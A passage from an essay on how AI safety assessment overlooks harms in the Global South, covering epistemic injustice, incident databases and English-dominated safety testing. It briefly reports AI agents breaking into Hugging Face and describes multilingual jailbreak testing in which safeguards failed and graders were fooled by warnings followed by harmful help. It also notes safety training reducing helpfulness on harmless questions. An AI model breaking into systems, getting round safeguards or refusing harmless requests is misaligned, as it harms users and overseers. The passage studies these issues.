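No comparable experiment on AI risk claims appears to exist, but one would not be hard to run. The participants should be people who assess AI, such as contributors to the International AI Safety Report and staff of government testing institutes. Researchers would give them short reports of AI failures and randomly attribute each to a government laboratory in the United States or Ghana.

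The failure should be equally relevant wherever it was found, which the medical experiments could not ensure. For example, every report could describe a medical chatbot, used worldwide, that gives a dangerous answer to a question in English. Half the reports would contain only the laboratory's conclusion. The others would add its test protocol, its record of past warnings and logs the developer has confirmed as genuine. Participants would estimate the probability that the failure is real and, separately, say whether they would open an inquiry.

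The results could then distinguish between several explanations:

- If assessors doubt Ghana's bare conclusions but believe its full reports, they are probably reasoning from an average, not from prejudice.
- If they still doubt Ghana more after seeing the same protocol, record and logs, prejudice is the likeliest explanation.
- If they believe both laboratories equally but open fewer inquiries for Ghana, its warnings are being heard without effect.

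Ghana and the United States differ in wealth as well as in AI power. Adding Norway, a rich country without a frontier AI developer, to the comparison would help separate the effect of wealth from that of AI power.

The main practical difficulty is finding enough assessors. Judging by the confidence interval for the strength ratings, the experiment on English clinicians could reliably detect a gap of about 2 points. A study with 100 assessors whose ratings varied as much could reliably detect only a gap of nearly 4 points or more. It would detect a large prejudice but could easily miss one as small as the 1.35-point gap in the clinicians' strength ratings.

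The experiment also would not detect warnings that ministries never send. To find those, researchers would have to compare a ministry's internal records of AI failures with what it reported abroad, and ask its officials about any differences.

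## Are there AI harms that the common vocabulary of AI safety cannot express?

Liz Orembo, a Kenyan researcher at the policy institute Research ICT Africa, argues that the concepts behind international AI safety work leave out much of the harm that AI does in Africa. Whether this omission is a hermeneutical injustice depends on its cause.

### Model risk and deployment risk

The model risks Orembo has in mind are capabilities such as deceiving people, acting autonomously, breaking into computers or helping someone build a biological weapon. Her deployment risks depend on the society that uses the system, and they include discrimination, surveillance, exclusion and automated decisions that nobody can challenge. A model can therefore pass every frontier safety evaluation and still do harm elsewhere, because the people and institutions around it are different.

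*Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) describes an example from Kenya, where herders used an American image-recognition tool to check whether their cattle were malnourished. Its developers had trained it on Holstein, Angus and Hereford cattle, which are heavier than local breeds such as Boran and Sahiwal, so it repeatedly misdiagnosed malnutrition. The herders did not know about the training data and came to distrust the tool.

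Orembo also argues that safety rules tend to assume a safe background of working courts, data protection authorities with real power, reliable electricity, jobs that leave records, and a press that exposes failures. A developer's voluntary promise to disclose problems is useful where a regulator or journalist will act on the disclosure, but it may achieve very little elsewhere.

Her claim about frontier evaluations is correct, but it proves less than it seems to. A test of whether a model can help make a weapon is not designed to show whether it judges cattle correctly. Software that scores loans or checks welfare claims is often not a frontier model, so nobody would give it a frontier evaluation. The distinction between capability and deployment risk is also blurred in places. Orembo counts a medical translation model that fails in an untested language as a deployment risk, though one could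 equally say that the model lacks a capability. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) already makes the general point, stating that evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, including its tools, environment and users.

### Missing, unshared or low priority

An assessment may leave out a harm for any of three reasons:

- The concept is missing. Even the people harmed cannot say clearly what is wrong, as when nobody had yet named sexual harassment.
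- The concept exists, but assessors do not share it. Kay and colleagues mention transgender people, whose experiences others often misinterpret in societies with little understanding of gender variance.
- Assessors share the concept but give it low priority. They understand the harm and have decided to work on something else.

A hermeneutical gap exists only when a concept is missing or not shared. Giving a harm low priority may be unwise or unfair, but new words would not change that priority. A hermeneutical gap is an injustice only if the people it hurts have been kept from shaping the shared concepts.

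Orembo's examples include credit-scoring systems that quietly exclude informal workers. Anthony and colleagues explain the mechanism in ordinary language, so the concept is not missing here: financial records show who has formal assets and miss what people own outside the banking system. A standard audit could still overlook the harm. Suppose a lender checks 1,000 scored applicants and finds that its system wrongly refuses 5% of the men and 5% of the women. The audit suggests equal treatment, but it omits 600 market traders whom the lender turned away before scoring because they had no records. This lender is fair if fairness means equal error rates, but not if it means an equal chance to borrow. Assessors and traders may therefore both use the word "fairness" but mean different things by it.

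Another example is a digital identity programme that citizens cannot meaningfully refuse. Privacy and consent are familiar concepts in human rights law, and the UN Scientific Panel discusses the monitoring of whole populations under the right to privacy. But consent usually means one person's consent. If a clan regards information about its members as belonging to all of them, one member's registration may expose the rest, and a form with space for one signature gives them nowhere to object. In that case, the clan has a concept that the programme's designers do not share.

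Orembo's example of an automated welfare system that allows no appeal is the clearest case of a harm that already has a name. Lawyers and the UN Scientific Panel both call what is missing an effective remedy. Anthony and colleagues describe an Indian system for detecting welfare fraud that removed 1.9 million claimants. A re-examination of 200,000 of these cases found that the system had wrongly removed 15,000 people, or 7.5%. If those cases were typical, it would have wrongly removed over 140,000 people in total. Some claimants brought documents to prove they were eligible, but front-line officials believed the algorithm instead.

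These claimants could explain exactly what had gone wrong, so they did not lack the concepts to describe it. The officials gave them too little credibility and the software too much. This is testimonial injustice, as Fricker defines it, if the officials distrusted the claimants out of prejudice, for example against poor people. If the officials would have trusted the software over anyone, their mistake was still dangerous, but it was not testimonial injustice.

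Many deployment harms thus already have names in human rights law and in research on algorithmic fairness, the study of how automated decisions treat different groups. The UN Scientific Panel cites an analysis of more than 700 decisions by European data protection authorities that researchers used to develop a practical method for assessing a system's effects on human rights. The first International AI Safety Report, in 2025, also covered bias and privacy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* dropped them after consultation to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, so their absence reflects a narrower scope rather than a lack of vocabulary.

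Britain made a similar choice when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Kyle (2025), the technology secretary, wrote to a parliamentary committee that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech because his department was addressing them through other programmes. The people who made this decision already had the concept of bias and were setting priorities. Their decision is reasonable for Britain, which has other offices to address these issues. But a claimant in a country without such offices gains nothing from British fairness programmes, and may depend on the international bodies to notice the harm.

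Missing concepts are harder to find, because describing one begins to supply it. A recent candidate is "AI psychosis", which the UN Scientific Panel lists among new clinical terms that have entered discussion as evidence of harm from chatbots has grown. Before the term appeared, families who saw a relative's delusions deepen in conversation with a chatbot may have struggled to explain what was happening. That would have been a gap, but probably not an injustice, since nobody had kept chatbot users as a group from shaping medical language. There may be other gaps that nobody has described yet.

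### What fourteen experts meant by privacy and fairness

The best recent evidence of unshared concepts comes from *Lost in Translation* (Oguine, Oguine and colleagues, 2026). It reports interviews with 14 experts from Bangladesh, France, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico, New Zealand, Nigeria, the United States and Zambia. Each expert had worked on AI and knew a particular culture well. The researchers had identified 62 suitable people, of whom 17 agreed to take part. In video interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the researchers asked the experts to define bias, explainability, fairness, transparency and privacy "based on your cultural context", and then to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. They coded the transcripts for themes.

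Four patterns of risk emerged:

- **Extractive data practices.** Companies collect data and cultural knowledge without meaningful consent.
- **Loss of local power and agency.** Outsiders design the systems, and local people can only use them.
- **Labour and economic exploitation.** People who label data or moderate content are poorly paid, and some must view violent material with little protection.
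- **Representation gaps and epistemic harm.** Systems fail to reflect local languages, accents and knowledge.

The experts described all four risks clearly enough for an assessor to understand them easily. If assessments omit these risks, it is more likely because assessors give them low priority than because assessors lack the concepts to describe them.

The definitions of the five values are better evidence of a gap. One expert said that privacy laws recognise only the individual, whereas "from our perspective, privacy includes the collective". For several experts, fairness depended on whether people could access a system at all. Transparency meant being able to question a system and trust the answer. An expert described farmers who asked how an AI tool had predicted rain. Nobody could explain, and the farmers became uneasy about sharing their data. Oguine and colleagues call such differences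 translation gaps.

Collective privacy is the strongest example of an unshared concept. If a company gathers information about a whole community and every person has signed a consent form, an assessor who looks only for breaches of individual consent will find none. The other two examples are less convincing because assessors already know what access and accountability are, and the disagreement is mostly about whether "fairness" and "transparency" should include them.

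The study cannot show how common these differences are, because the sample was small and not random, and three of the 14 experts came from Bangladesh. Asking people to define a word according to their culture also encourages them to emphasise what makes that culture distinctive. The paper credits a remark that Māori people "talk about us, rather than I" to a participant it lists as Bangladeshi, so at least one label may be wrong. Above all, the researchers asked about general frameworks for AI ethics and did not interview risk assessors, so their findings suggest where assessors might misunderstand people but do not show that they do.

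### When a measure does the work of a concept

A harm may have no influence on an assessment if nobody measures it, even when everyone shares a concept for it. Assessors rely heavily on benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) and on databases of AI incidents. A harm that no benchmark or incident category covers cannot enter an assessment as a score or a count. Measures therefore limit what assessors can take as evidence, much as vocabulary limits what people can say.

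*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and finds that 81% test only predefined, known risks, for instance by giving a model a fixed list of prompts. It also warns against treating a score as the harm itself, since halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm from toxic language.

Incident databases could catch harms that nobody predicted, but they depend mostly on the news. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) finds that three countries account for 60% of the incidents in one database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) studies 1,331 incidents involving children, none of which includes a child's own account. Slow harms are especially easy to miss. The same study notes that emotional dependency and subtle persuasion rarely produce a single event that someone can report.

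A few submissions can also change what an incident database shows. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) reports that one prolific contributor often supplies many of the news reports attached to an incident in the AI Incident Database, so the number of reports is a poor guide to public attention. For *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched the same database for American cases in which a chatbot encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found only two incidents from 2024. For 2025 they found 12 entries, which they estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 instances. Three of the 12 were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. A company can therefore make thousands of cases visible at once by publishing a figure.

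Legal definitions further limit which harms get recorded. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the European Union's AI Act defines a "serious incident" in a way that excludes many harms most people would call serious. California's law, and New York's from 2027, apply to only a few frontier developers and cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required anyone to report AI incidents. The two American laws do not cover wrongful loan refusals in Nairobi, however many people are affected.

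Harms without a measure can still reach assessors as individual cases. The UN Scientific Panel's report describes a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot, citing his mother's testimony to the US Congress. The case reached the panel because Congress had heard and recorded it. This supports Orembo's point about the safe background, that courts, legislatures and newspapers turn private harm into public evidence, and that where they are weak, similar harm may go unrecorded.

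Mengesha and colleagues offer a method that could help. They ask analysts to specify who is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, which event to count, and over what period. For Orembo's welfare example, analysts might ask how many people whose claims are reviewed by an automated system lose a benefit they are entitled to and receive no hearing, per year. The answer would normally come from an appeals office, but part of the harm is that no such office exists. Analysts would need a substitute, such as the re-examination of cases in India. If even experts cannot estimate the figure to within a factor of 100, Mengesha and colleagues recommend recording that the evidence is insufficient. That is much better than leaving a blank, which readers may take to mean that no harm occurred.

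Their method works less well for harms that nobody can count as events. If people in a community gradually start taking their land disputes to an AI system instead of their elders, the harm may not occur on any particular day. Analysts could count how many disputes the elders settle each year, but they would know to do so only if somebody from the community had explained why it mattered. Without that explanation, the lack of a measure is a hermeneutical gap as well as a technical problem.

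### Why assessors concentrate on the frontier

Orembo accepts that fears about frontier models are legitimate, and international bodies have good reasons to put them first. These dangers cross borders. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Mythos and other advanced models found long-hidden flaws in software used worldwide. The UN Scientific Panel reports that the number of security fixes in the Firefox browser rose from 20 or 30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026. An attacker who found such flaws first could use them against a hospital in Lusaka as easily as one in London. The panel considers the Global South disproportionately vulnerable to misuse of AI because it has less capacity to limit the damage. Frontier testing therefore protects people in non-leading states too.

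Some mistakes with frontier AI may also be impossible to reverse. Once a developer releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), nobody can recall them. A government can restore a benefit that an algorithm wrongly stopped, although not always before the claimant suffers lasting harm. But an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over advanced AI could leave no institution able to repair the damage.

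OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which showed that loss of control is not only a theoretical danger. People who had dismissed loss of control as a distraction from real harm were wrong.

Finally, few organisations can do this work. The UN Scientific Panel points out that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Testers also need access that only the developers can grant. A national auditor or court is more likely to be able to examine a welfare system, at least where it has the power to demand the records. International bodies may do the most good by concentrating on what countries cannot do alone.

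That argument is strongest for harms that stay within one country. Deployment harms also cross borders when a developer sells the same product in many places. Ten health ministries might each find a few failures and take them for local accidents. Only a body that collects reports from all ten could see that the product is at fault, and it would not need access to the model.

The argument for the frontier focus is about where to spend scarce testing time, but recording a harm takes far fewer resources than testing for it. A body could devote most of its budget to loss of control and still keep a category for people who cannot appeal against an automated decision. Without that category, the low priority given to this harm can become self-confirming, because nobody collects the evidence and assessors then find little sign of harm the next time.

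## When does failing to understand others' concepts of AI harm become willful?

An assessment body may leave out a harm because nobody there has a concept for it. The omission seems innocent unless someone else had the concept for years and kept trying to explain it to the staff. Since 2011, philosophers have argued about when such ignorance deserves blame.

### Who lacks the concept?

In Fricker's main example of hermeneutical injustice, women suffered sexual harassment before anyone, including them, had a name for it. Rebecca Mason objects in *Two kinds of unknowing* (2011) that Fricker mistakes the vocabulary of dominant groups for everybody's. Marginalised people often understand their own experience well and have words for it, while the dominant group does not. A gap in the dominant vocabulary may therefore involve hermeneutical injustice towards the marginalised group, or blameworthy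 ignorance in the dominant one.

Gaile Pohlhaus, in *Relational Knowing and Epistemic Injustice* (2012), calls the blameworthy kind of failure willful hermeneutical ignorance, in which people in dominant positions refuse to acknowledge concepts that marginalised people have developed from their own experience. Landström (2022), in *On hermeneutical openness and wilful hermeneutical ignorance*, explains Pohlhaus's reasoning. What people notice depends on their social position, but they need one another's help to develop concepts that describe it. A servant has to learn how her employer sees the world, while the employer can manage without knowing how she sees it, so she is more likely to notice where the common concepts fail. If she offers a better one, the employer may see no use for it, because it describes things the employer has never had to notice. Pohlhaus thinks people dismissed "date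 rape" and "white privilege" in this way, before learning how to use the terms.

Pohlhaus calls this ignorance willful because nobody's social position makes it inevitable. People can learn a concept from those who use it well, if they are willing to make mistakes and accept correction. Learning it may be uncomfortable, since they may come to see advantages they did not earn.

In *A Cautionary Tale*, Dotson (2012) examines how excluding people from inquiry damages what a society knows. Landström reports that Dotson calls one form of this exclusion contributory injustice. The speaker can explain her experience, but the hearer keeps using prejudiced concepts when better ones are available, so she cannot add to what the community knows. Dotson holds both the prejudiced concepts and the individual hearer responsible.

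Fricker (2016), in *Epistemic Injustice and the Preservation of Ignorance*, replies that her account always allowed for groups with concepts of their own. The shared resources in her account are only the concepts that almost anyone can use and expect almost anyone else to understand. Her example is Caribbean migration to Britain after the Second World War. The migrants thought of themselves as British citizens and expected the country to honour that status, while white Britons debated whether to accept or reject them. The migrants understood their own situation but could not make white Britons understand it.

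Fricker is slower than her critics to blame the hearer. She holds that people who lack a concept are normally not at fault for failing to understand a speaker who uses it. They are to blame if they resist the concept out of self-interest, or if they could reasonably have noticed that their own concepts were inadequate. Even then, they are responsible only for their own part in a wider injustice that no individual committed.

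She also distinguishes hermeneutical injustice from what the philosopher Charles Mills calls white ignorance, a self-serving failure by white people as a group to face facts about race. British films about the war, for instance, left out the Black soldiers who fought in it. Audiences had the concepts to understand that these soldiers existed but lacked the knowledge. The two problems overlap when a dominant group keeps a concept out of general use because doing so serves the group's interests. This overlap comes closest to what Pohlhaus describes.

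Goetze (2018) builds on Fricker's reply in *Hermeneutical Dissent and the Species of Hermeneutical Injustice* and sorts cases by who has the concept. Several examples follow Wendy Sanford, a conservative American who learned about postpartum depression at a feminist meeting. Goetze imagines parts of her later story.

| Type | Who has the concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Effacement | Nobody | Women harassed at work before "sexual harassment" had a name |
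| Isolation | Only the speaker | The last member of an Indigenous culture, explaining what hunting means to him |
| Separation | Another marginalised group, but not the speaker or her own group | Sanford before the meeting |
| Ghettoization | The speaker and her own group | Caribbean migrants in Britain |
| Exportation | The speaker and another group, but not her own | Sanford explaining her depression to her husband |
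| Obstruction | The speaker, her own group and some others | Sanford after the idea has spread, facing people who still resist it |

The classification shows where a concept is missing, but not whether anyone is to blame. In effacement, no one can be refusing the concept, because it does not exist yet. In obstruction, some hearers may be resisting the concept while others have never heard of it.

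### A test for willful ignorance

Taken together, these arguments suggest that assessors' failure to understand a concept is willful if it meets four conditions:

- **The concept was available.** Someone had worked it out and explained it in a form the assessors could use.
- **The assessors met it.** It reached them in a submission, at a meeting or in research they were supposed to read. Deliberately avoiding it counts as meeting it.
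- **They declined to engage.** They set it aside without finding out what its users meant or trying it on a case.
- **The refusal served their position.** The concept threatened something they valued, such as their authority or funding, and this helps to explain why they refused it.

Assessors are not always responsible for whether a concept is available to them. Fricker points out that oppressed groups sometimes have good reason to keep a concept to themselves. In the segregated American South, the writer Alice Walker's parents taught their children to see white people as morally stunted, an idea they could hardly have shared with their white neighbours. A community may likewise prefer not to explain its ideas to a foreign committee, and the committee then cannot be blamed for not knowing them.

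The condition about self-interest is the hardest to establish. Ignoring a new concept nearly always saves work, so showing that assessors benefited proves little. A double standard would be better evidence. Suppose a committee accepts a rough definition of "loss of control" but rejects an equally rough definition of "data extraction" as imprecise. If only "data extraction" would embarrass the companies that lend the committee computing power, self-interest is a likely explanation.

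Members of the committee might not notice this. *Wilful hermeneutical ignorance to the (qualified) rescue of knowledge-first* (2024) argues that a willfully ignorant belief can count as unjustified only because of factors the believer is unaware of. If so, the members can't settle the matter by introspection, and someone else has to compare the concepts they accepted with those they rejected.

### What "bias" and "misuse" leave out

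Writers from the Global South have offered concepts for harms that could remain even if an AI system were unbiased and worked equally well for everyone, and nobody misused it.

Digital colonialism concerns the terms on which a country gets its technology. Mudeyi and Effoduh (2025), in *TWAILing AI Governance*, compare data to the raw materials that empires took from their colonies. Foreign companies collect data from Africans, use it to improve their models and give little in return. Mudeyi and Effoduh's example is Facebook's Free Basics, which offered Africans free internet access while collecting large amounts of their data. They also describe how investment treaties that protect foreign companies' profits can prevent a government from passing stricter data protection laws.

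Suppose a developer trains a diagnostic model on a Kenyan hospital's records, and the model works equally well for all Kenyans. An audit for bias would find nothing wrong. But the hospital may now have to pay whatever the developer asks for a product made from its own records, and a treaty may stop the government from changing the terms.

Coloniality refers to hierarchies that outlasted colonial rule, and the coloniality of AI concerns whose knowledge counts. European empires suppressed Indigenous knowledge and imposed their own, and Mudeyi and Effoduh see the same hierarchy when African states must adapt to AI rules they had little part in writing. Sequera Buzarquis, in *Towards Building AI Governance from a Global South Perspective*, lists assumptions in AI systems that may conflict with other worldviews, including individualism, linear time and the separation of nature from culture. For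 example, a chatbot could explain land only as property even in flawless Quechua, and better language data would not remove that assumption.

According to relational accounts of harm, a relationship can be harmed even when each person in it is content. Some of these accounts draw on ubuntu, a southern African tradition of thought often summed up as the idea that a person is a person through other people. Suppose young people in a village start taking their troubles to a chatbot instead of to their aunts and grandparents. The chatbot gives good advice and they are satisfied. Assessors who study users one at a time would count this as a success, even though the older people no longer know who needs help and the young never learn how to give it.

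### Race in AI safety research

The best recent data on what AI safety researchers count as harm concern race. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) start from the theorist Sylvia Wynter's argument that the modern West treats white, bourgeois man as if he stood for all humanity. They infer that a field shaped by this idea would reserve "safety" for threats to people like him and treat harm to Black people as mere "bias".

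To test this, they collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. They had language models sort the papers by topic, using a narrow definition of safety that centres on misalignment (AI pursuing the wrong goals), misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. This produced 2,182 papers on safety and 4,226 on ethics. Of these, 254 focused on race. Silva and Oduro set out three expectations and the results that would contradict them:

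| Expectation | What would contradict it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Research on racial harm stays out of the conferences where safety research appears | It grows there alongside safety research | Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, but 55% of race-focused papers appeared at three ethics conferences that published 2.5% of all the papers |
| Safety research relies on measurements of models | It uses evidence from people, deployed systems and audits about as often as ethics research does | Human studies appeared in 1.1% of safety papers and 10.5% of ethics papers, and audits in 0.4% and 4.9% |
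| Researchers describe racial harm as bias, not as a safety problem | They describe it in safety terms | Only 3 of the 254 race-focused papers used safety terms |

Eight safety papers mentioned race, but none named Black communities. Several papers found that filters for toxic language harm speakers of African American English, but they presented this as a question of ethics rather than safety, even though the filters are a safety measure.

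A second language model mostly gave the same labels for race. Where the two models' labels differed, one author checked the abstracts and sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. The study misses any discussion of race that appears only in the body of a paper.

Silva and Oduro instructed the models to classify most work on social bias in language models as ethics, and they acknowledge that this accounts for part of their finding that race research falls outside safety. They therefore also rely on measures they consider independent of the labels. However, one of these, how often safety papers mention race, still depends on the labels, because the rule removes many papers about race from the safety group before the count. The figures on where race-focused papers appear and which terms they use are stronger evidence.

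The silence about race may also have a more ordinary explanation than Wynter's, which is that much of the research is technical, such as interpreting what happens inside a model. The abstracts of 37% of the safety papers described no harm. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers dealt mainly with controlling AI systems, scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so researchers at these conferences also rarely wrote about the catastrophes that motivate their field. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is treated as catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed and not on how severe the harm is, but they did not measure severity.

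The study shows that concepts of racial harm were available to safety researchers, often at the same conferences, since about two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at mainstream ones. It does not show that safety researchers read those papers, refused to engage with them or benefited from refusing. They are even less likely to have encountered concepts from the Global South at these conferences, because only 42 of the ethics papers (1%) dealt mainly with the Global South or decolonial perspectives.

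### What the international bodies have taken up

The UN Scientific Panel's preliminary report covers many of the problems that the term "digital colonialism" describes. The panel warns that countries relying on foreign models, cloud services and data may be able to use AI but have little say over its standards, its safeguards or how well it suits local conditions. It recognises that the power to withdraw computing resources can be used to coerce dependent countries. It also sees a risk that training on consolidated datasets will favour dominant languages and perspectives and marginalise others.

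The panel also criticises the evidence available to it. Research on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-language settings, and economic studies tend to cover large firms and formal work, so they are likely to miss people such as market traders. The panel adds that safeguards may not fit local patterns of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that uses mobile money and a local language.

This counts as uptake even though the panel writes about dependence and capacity rather than colonialism, because assessors can take up a concept by looking for the harms it describes, whatever they call them. But it is only partial. The panel presents dependence mainly as a lack of capacity, which investment, training and cheaper access could reduce. Mudeyi and Effoduh see dependence as a relationship from which foreign companies profit and which treaties protect, and more computing power would not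 change those treaties.

Manushya Foundation's *Statement on the preliminary report of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026) makes a similar complaint more sharply, accusing the panel of naming the harms but refusing to name who profits. Taken literally, this is wrong, because the panel charts the revenues of Anthropic and OpenAI and names NVIDIA, TSMC and ASML as dominant in stages of the supply chain. The foundation has a stronger case when it objects that the panel does not make the companies' ownership and business model its central finding. Still, some of the panel's caution may come from its mandate, which allows it to inform policy but not to prescribe it.

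The panel had opportunities to encounter these ideas. Its members come from every UN region, and in April the South Centre (2026), an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, published priorities and recommendations for the panel. To show that the panel was willfully ignorant, a critic would need to know whether its members discussed the coloniality of AI and why they chose to write about capacity instead.

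The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also gives some evidence against the charge. Silva and Oduro note that it groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, which is broader than their own definition of safety. They also cite it on frontier developers' safety frameworks, most of which have no trigger for discriminatory harm (NVIDIA's and Cohere's do). The report's writers had engaged with bias and privacy before dropping them, so dropping them does not meet the third condition of the test. This does not show how they would treat coloniality or relational harm.

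For neither body, then, does this evidence establish all four conditions.

### When rejecting a concept is only disagreement

Assessors may also reply that they considered a concept and found that it was vague or explained little. If so, they disagree with its users but are not ignorant of it. Philosophers who ask hearers to be more open allow for such disagreement. Landström writes that openness does not oblige anyone to agree or to give up their own view. For Goetze, a good listener tries to understand an unfamiliar concept before criticising it, but does not accept every concept on offer.

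Assessors could make a serious case against the concept of the coloniality of AI. Mudeyi and Effoduh find coloniality in Africa's dependence on foreign technology. They acknowledge that technology hubs are thriving in Lagos, Nairobi and Bangalore, but argue that the hierarchy survives because the hubs still work within global standards and markets. If both dependence and local success fit the concept, it is hard to see what evidence would count against it. Many rich countries also depend on the same few companies and, as the UN Scientific Panel found, cannot assess frontier models themselves. Market concentration might explain all of this without reference to empire.

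Assessors could compare the terms AI companies offer former colonies with those they offer equally poor countries that were never colonised. If the former colonies got worse terms, colonial history would explain something that market concentration does not. Assessors who ask for such evidence are taking the colonial concept of AI harm seriously.

Defenders of the concept may answer that it is meant to reveal harms, not to predict contract terms. Assessors should then judge it by whether it helps them find harms they would otherwise miss, such as a treaty that blocks a data protection law, and they can do that only by trying it on cases. Pohlhaus's argument is strongest here, because people who have never used a concept are poorly placed to call it useless.

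Outsiders could check whether assessors considered a concept before rejecting it by asking them to explain it in words its users would accept and to describe a case that it covers but "bias" does not. Assessors who can do both have engaged with the concept, even if they are wrong to reject it. The same standard applies to critics of AI safety who dismiss "misalignment" as science fiction without learning what researchers mean by it.

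No committee has time to do this for every new term. Fricker stresses that good inquiry is highly selective, because people cannot learn everything and do not need to. A concept that several affected communities have raised independently should therefore be considered before one that appears in a single essay.

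## Is the dominance of English in AI safety research an injustice or a gap in evidence?

AI safety researchers mostly write in English and mostly test AI models in English. Someone in northern Nigeria who asks a chatbot for medical advice in Hausa may therefore depend on safeguards that nobody has checked in that language. Three different things could be wrong:

- **Missing data.** Nobody knows how safe the model is in Hausa.
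- **Unequal protection.** The model gives harmful answers more often in Hausa than in English.
- **Exclusion from defining harm.** Hausa speakers had no say in what testers count as a harmful answer.

Any of these can occur without the others. A model might be safe in a language nobody has tested, and testers might evaluate a model thoroughly in a language using a list of harms that other people wrote.

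### How much of the research covers only English?

Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024. All appeared at conferences and workshops of the ACL, the main scholarly association for research on language and computing. The reviewers searched abstracts for "safe" or "safety", discarded the 28% of papers that were on other topics, and recorded which languages the rest studied. English-only papers outnumbered all others by 5 in 2020 and by 83 in 2024. Researchers studied English nearly ten times as often as Chinese, which came second. Most other languages appeared only in broad comparisons. Afrikaans, for instance, appeared in one paper, which covered about 30 languages.

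Just over half of the English-only papers never name the language studied, whereas every paper on other languages does. A reader could easily mistake a finding about English for a finding about language models in general.

Yong and colleagues chose the ACL's meetings as the most open to languages other than English, so their review may understate the imbalance. But it may also miss relevant work, such as studies of hate speech whose abstracts don't use the word "safety".

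*SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024 and found that 113 are only in English, which is the most widely repeated figure on test data. Ten others are only in Chinese, one each is only in Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean or French, and 16 combine English with other languages. One dataset covers 106 languages, but its creators translated the test cases automatically from English. The other 143 cover 31 languages in total. Röttger and colleagues found many of the datasets by asking for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit and following references, so they may have missed some that circulate mainly among speakers of languages other than English.

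In a later review of work up to 2026, *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World*, Mustafa and Wu (2026) examined 27 safety benchmarks, nearly all multilingual or in a language other than English. Only seven focused on low-resource languages, which have little digital text or few datasets for training and testing AI. Researchers commonly class Bengali as low-resource, even though it has about 230 million native speakers.

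Mustafa and Wu also looked at ten benchmarks of general ability, and nine focused on low-resource languages. They had picked the ten as models of good method, so the contrast exaggerates the difference between the two fields. But the benchmarks still show that researchers can collect original material in these languages when they set out to, so the shortage of safety tests can't be due only to a shortage of text or speakers.

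Even datasets that include a language may cover it badly. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, August 2026) audited the Hausa, Swahili and French portions of 20 datasets. One research team had used the same process to translate policy documents into Hausa and Swahili, but the translations scored about 93 for quality in Swahili and only 66 in Hausa, below the team's own standard. A Swahili dataset with 101,014 items combined three collections that the audit had already counted. None of the datasets had material originally written in Hausa or Swahili about self-harm or sexual content. For the audit, a single person graded each portion, though the whole team reviewed doubtful cases.

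### One test in ten languages

Because data is missing, it is unclear whether people who use languages other than English are actually less safe. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, January 2026) describes a 2025 exercise in which government testing institutes examined this question together. They tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu.

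They started from 699 English prompts in five categories: privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its safeguards. Human and machine translators produced more than 6,000 new prompts in the other nine languages, and native speakers checked them. Singapore's institute ran the models. A third AI model then graded whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. People at the institutes also graded the answers, and their grades overrode the model's when they differed.

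On average, 85% of one model's answers and 74% of the other's were acceptable. Results in every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of those in English, and most were slightly worse. Safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, the share of acceptable answers fell to about 50% on at least one model for each language. But on privacy, English scored 8 points below the best other language on one model and 14 points below on the other. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 points within a category, so a Swahili speaker's safety may depend more on which model they use than on which language they use.

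The automated grader disagreed with the human graders on more than 5% of answers in six languages, including 15% in Telugu and 19% in Japanese. Its most common mistake was to approve answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful help. A country that lacks human graders and relies on an automated one could therefore overestimate how safe a model is.

The gap of 10 to 15% may not hold for other languages. The institutes chose languages in which they had fluent staff, and AI models are likely to support those languages better than most. A model can also fail severely in one language despite a much higher average. Yong and colleagues cite older published scores for Vicuna, an early open model, which averaged 69 out of 100 for harmlessness across ten languages but scored only 18 in Bengali.

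The two models in the joint test are also old now. Onuoha and colleagues cite a 2026 retest of commercial models by Marx and Dunaiski, who found that developers had largely fixed a weakness in low-resource languages that testers had reported in 2023. In more demanding tests, the models still often gave harmful answers in those languages, so protection remained unequal. Developers have since released newer models.

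Safeguards can also make a model less useful. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with versions that had lost their safety training. They asked both versions harmless questions that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages, and had another AI model judge which answer was more helpful. Safety training usually reduced helpfulness more in the other languages than in English, and in most of them it also gave less protection than in English. The researchers used machine-translated questions, which could account for part of the difference.

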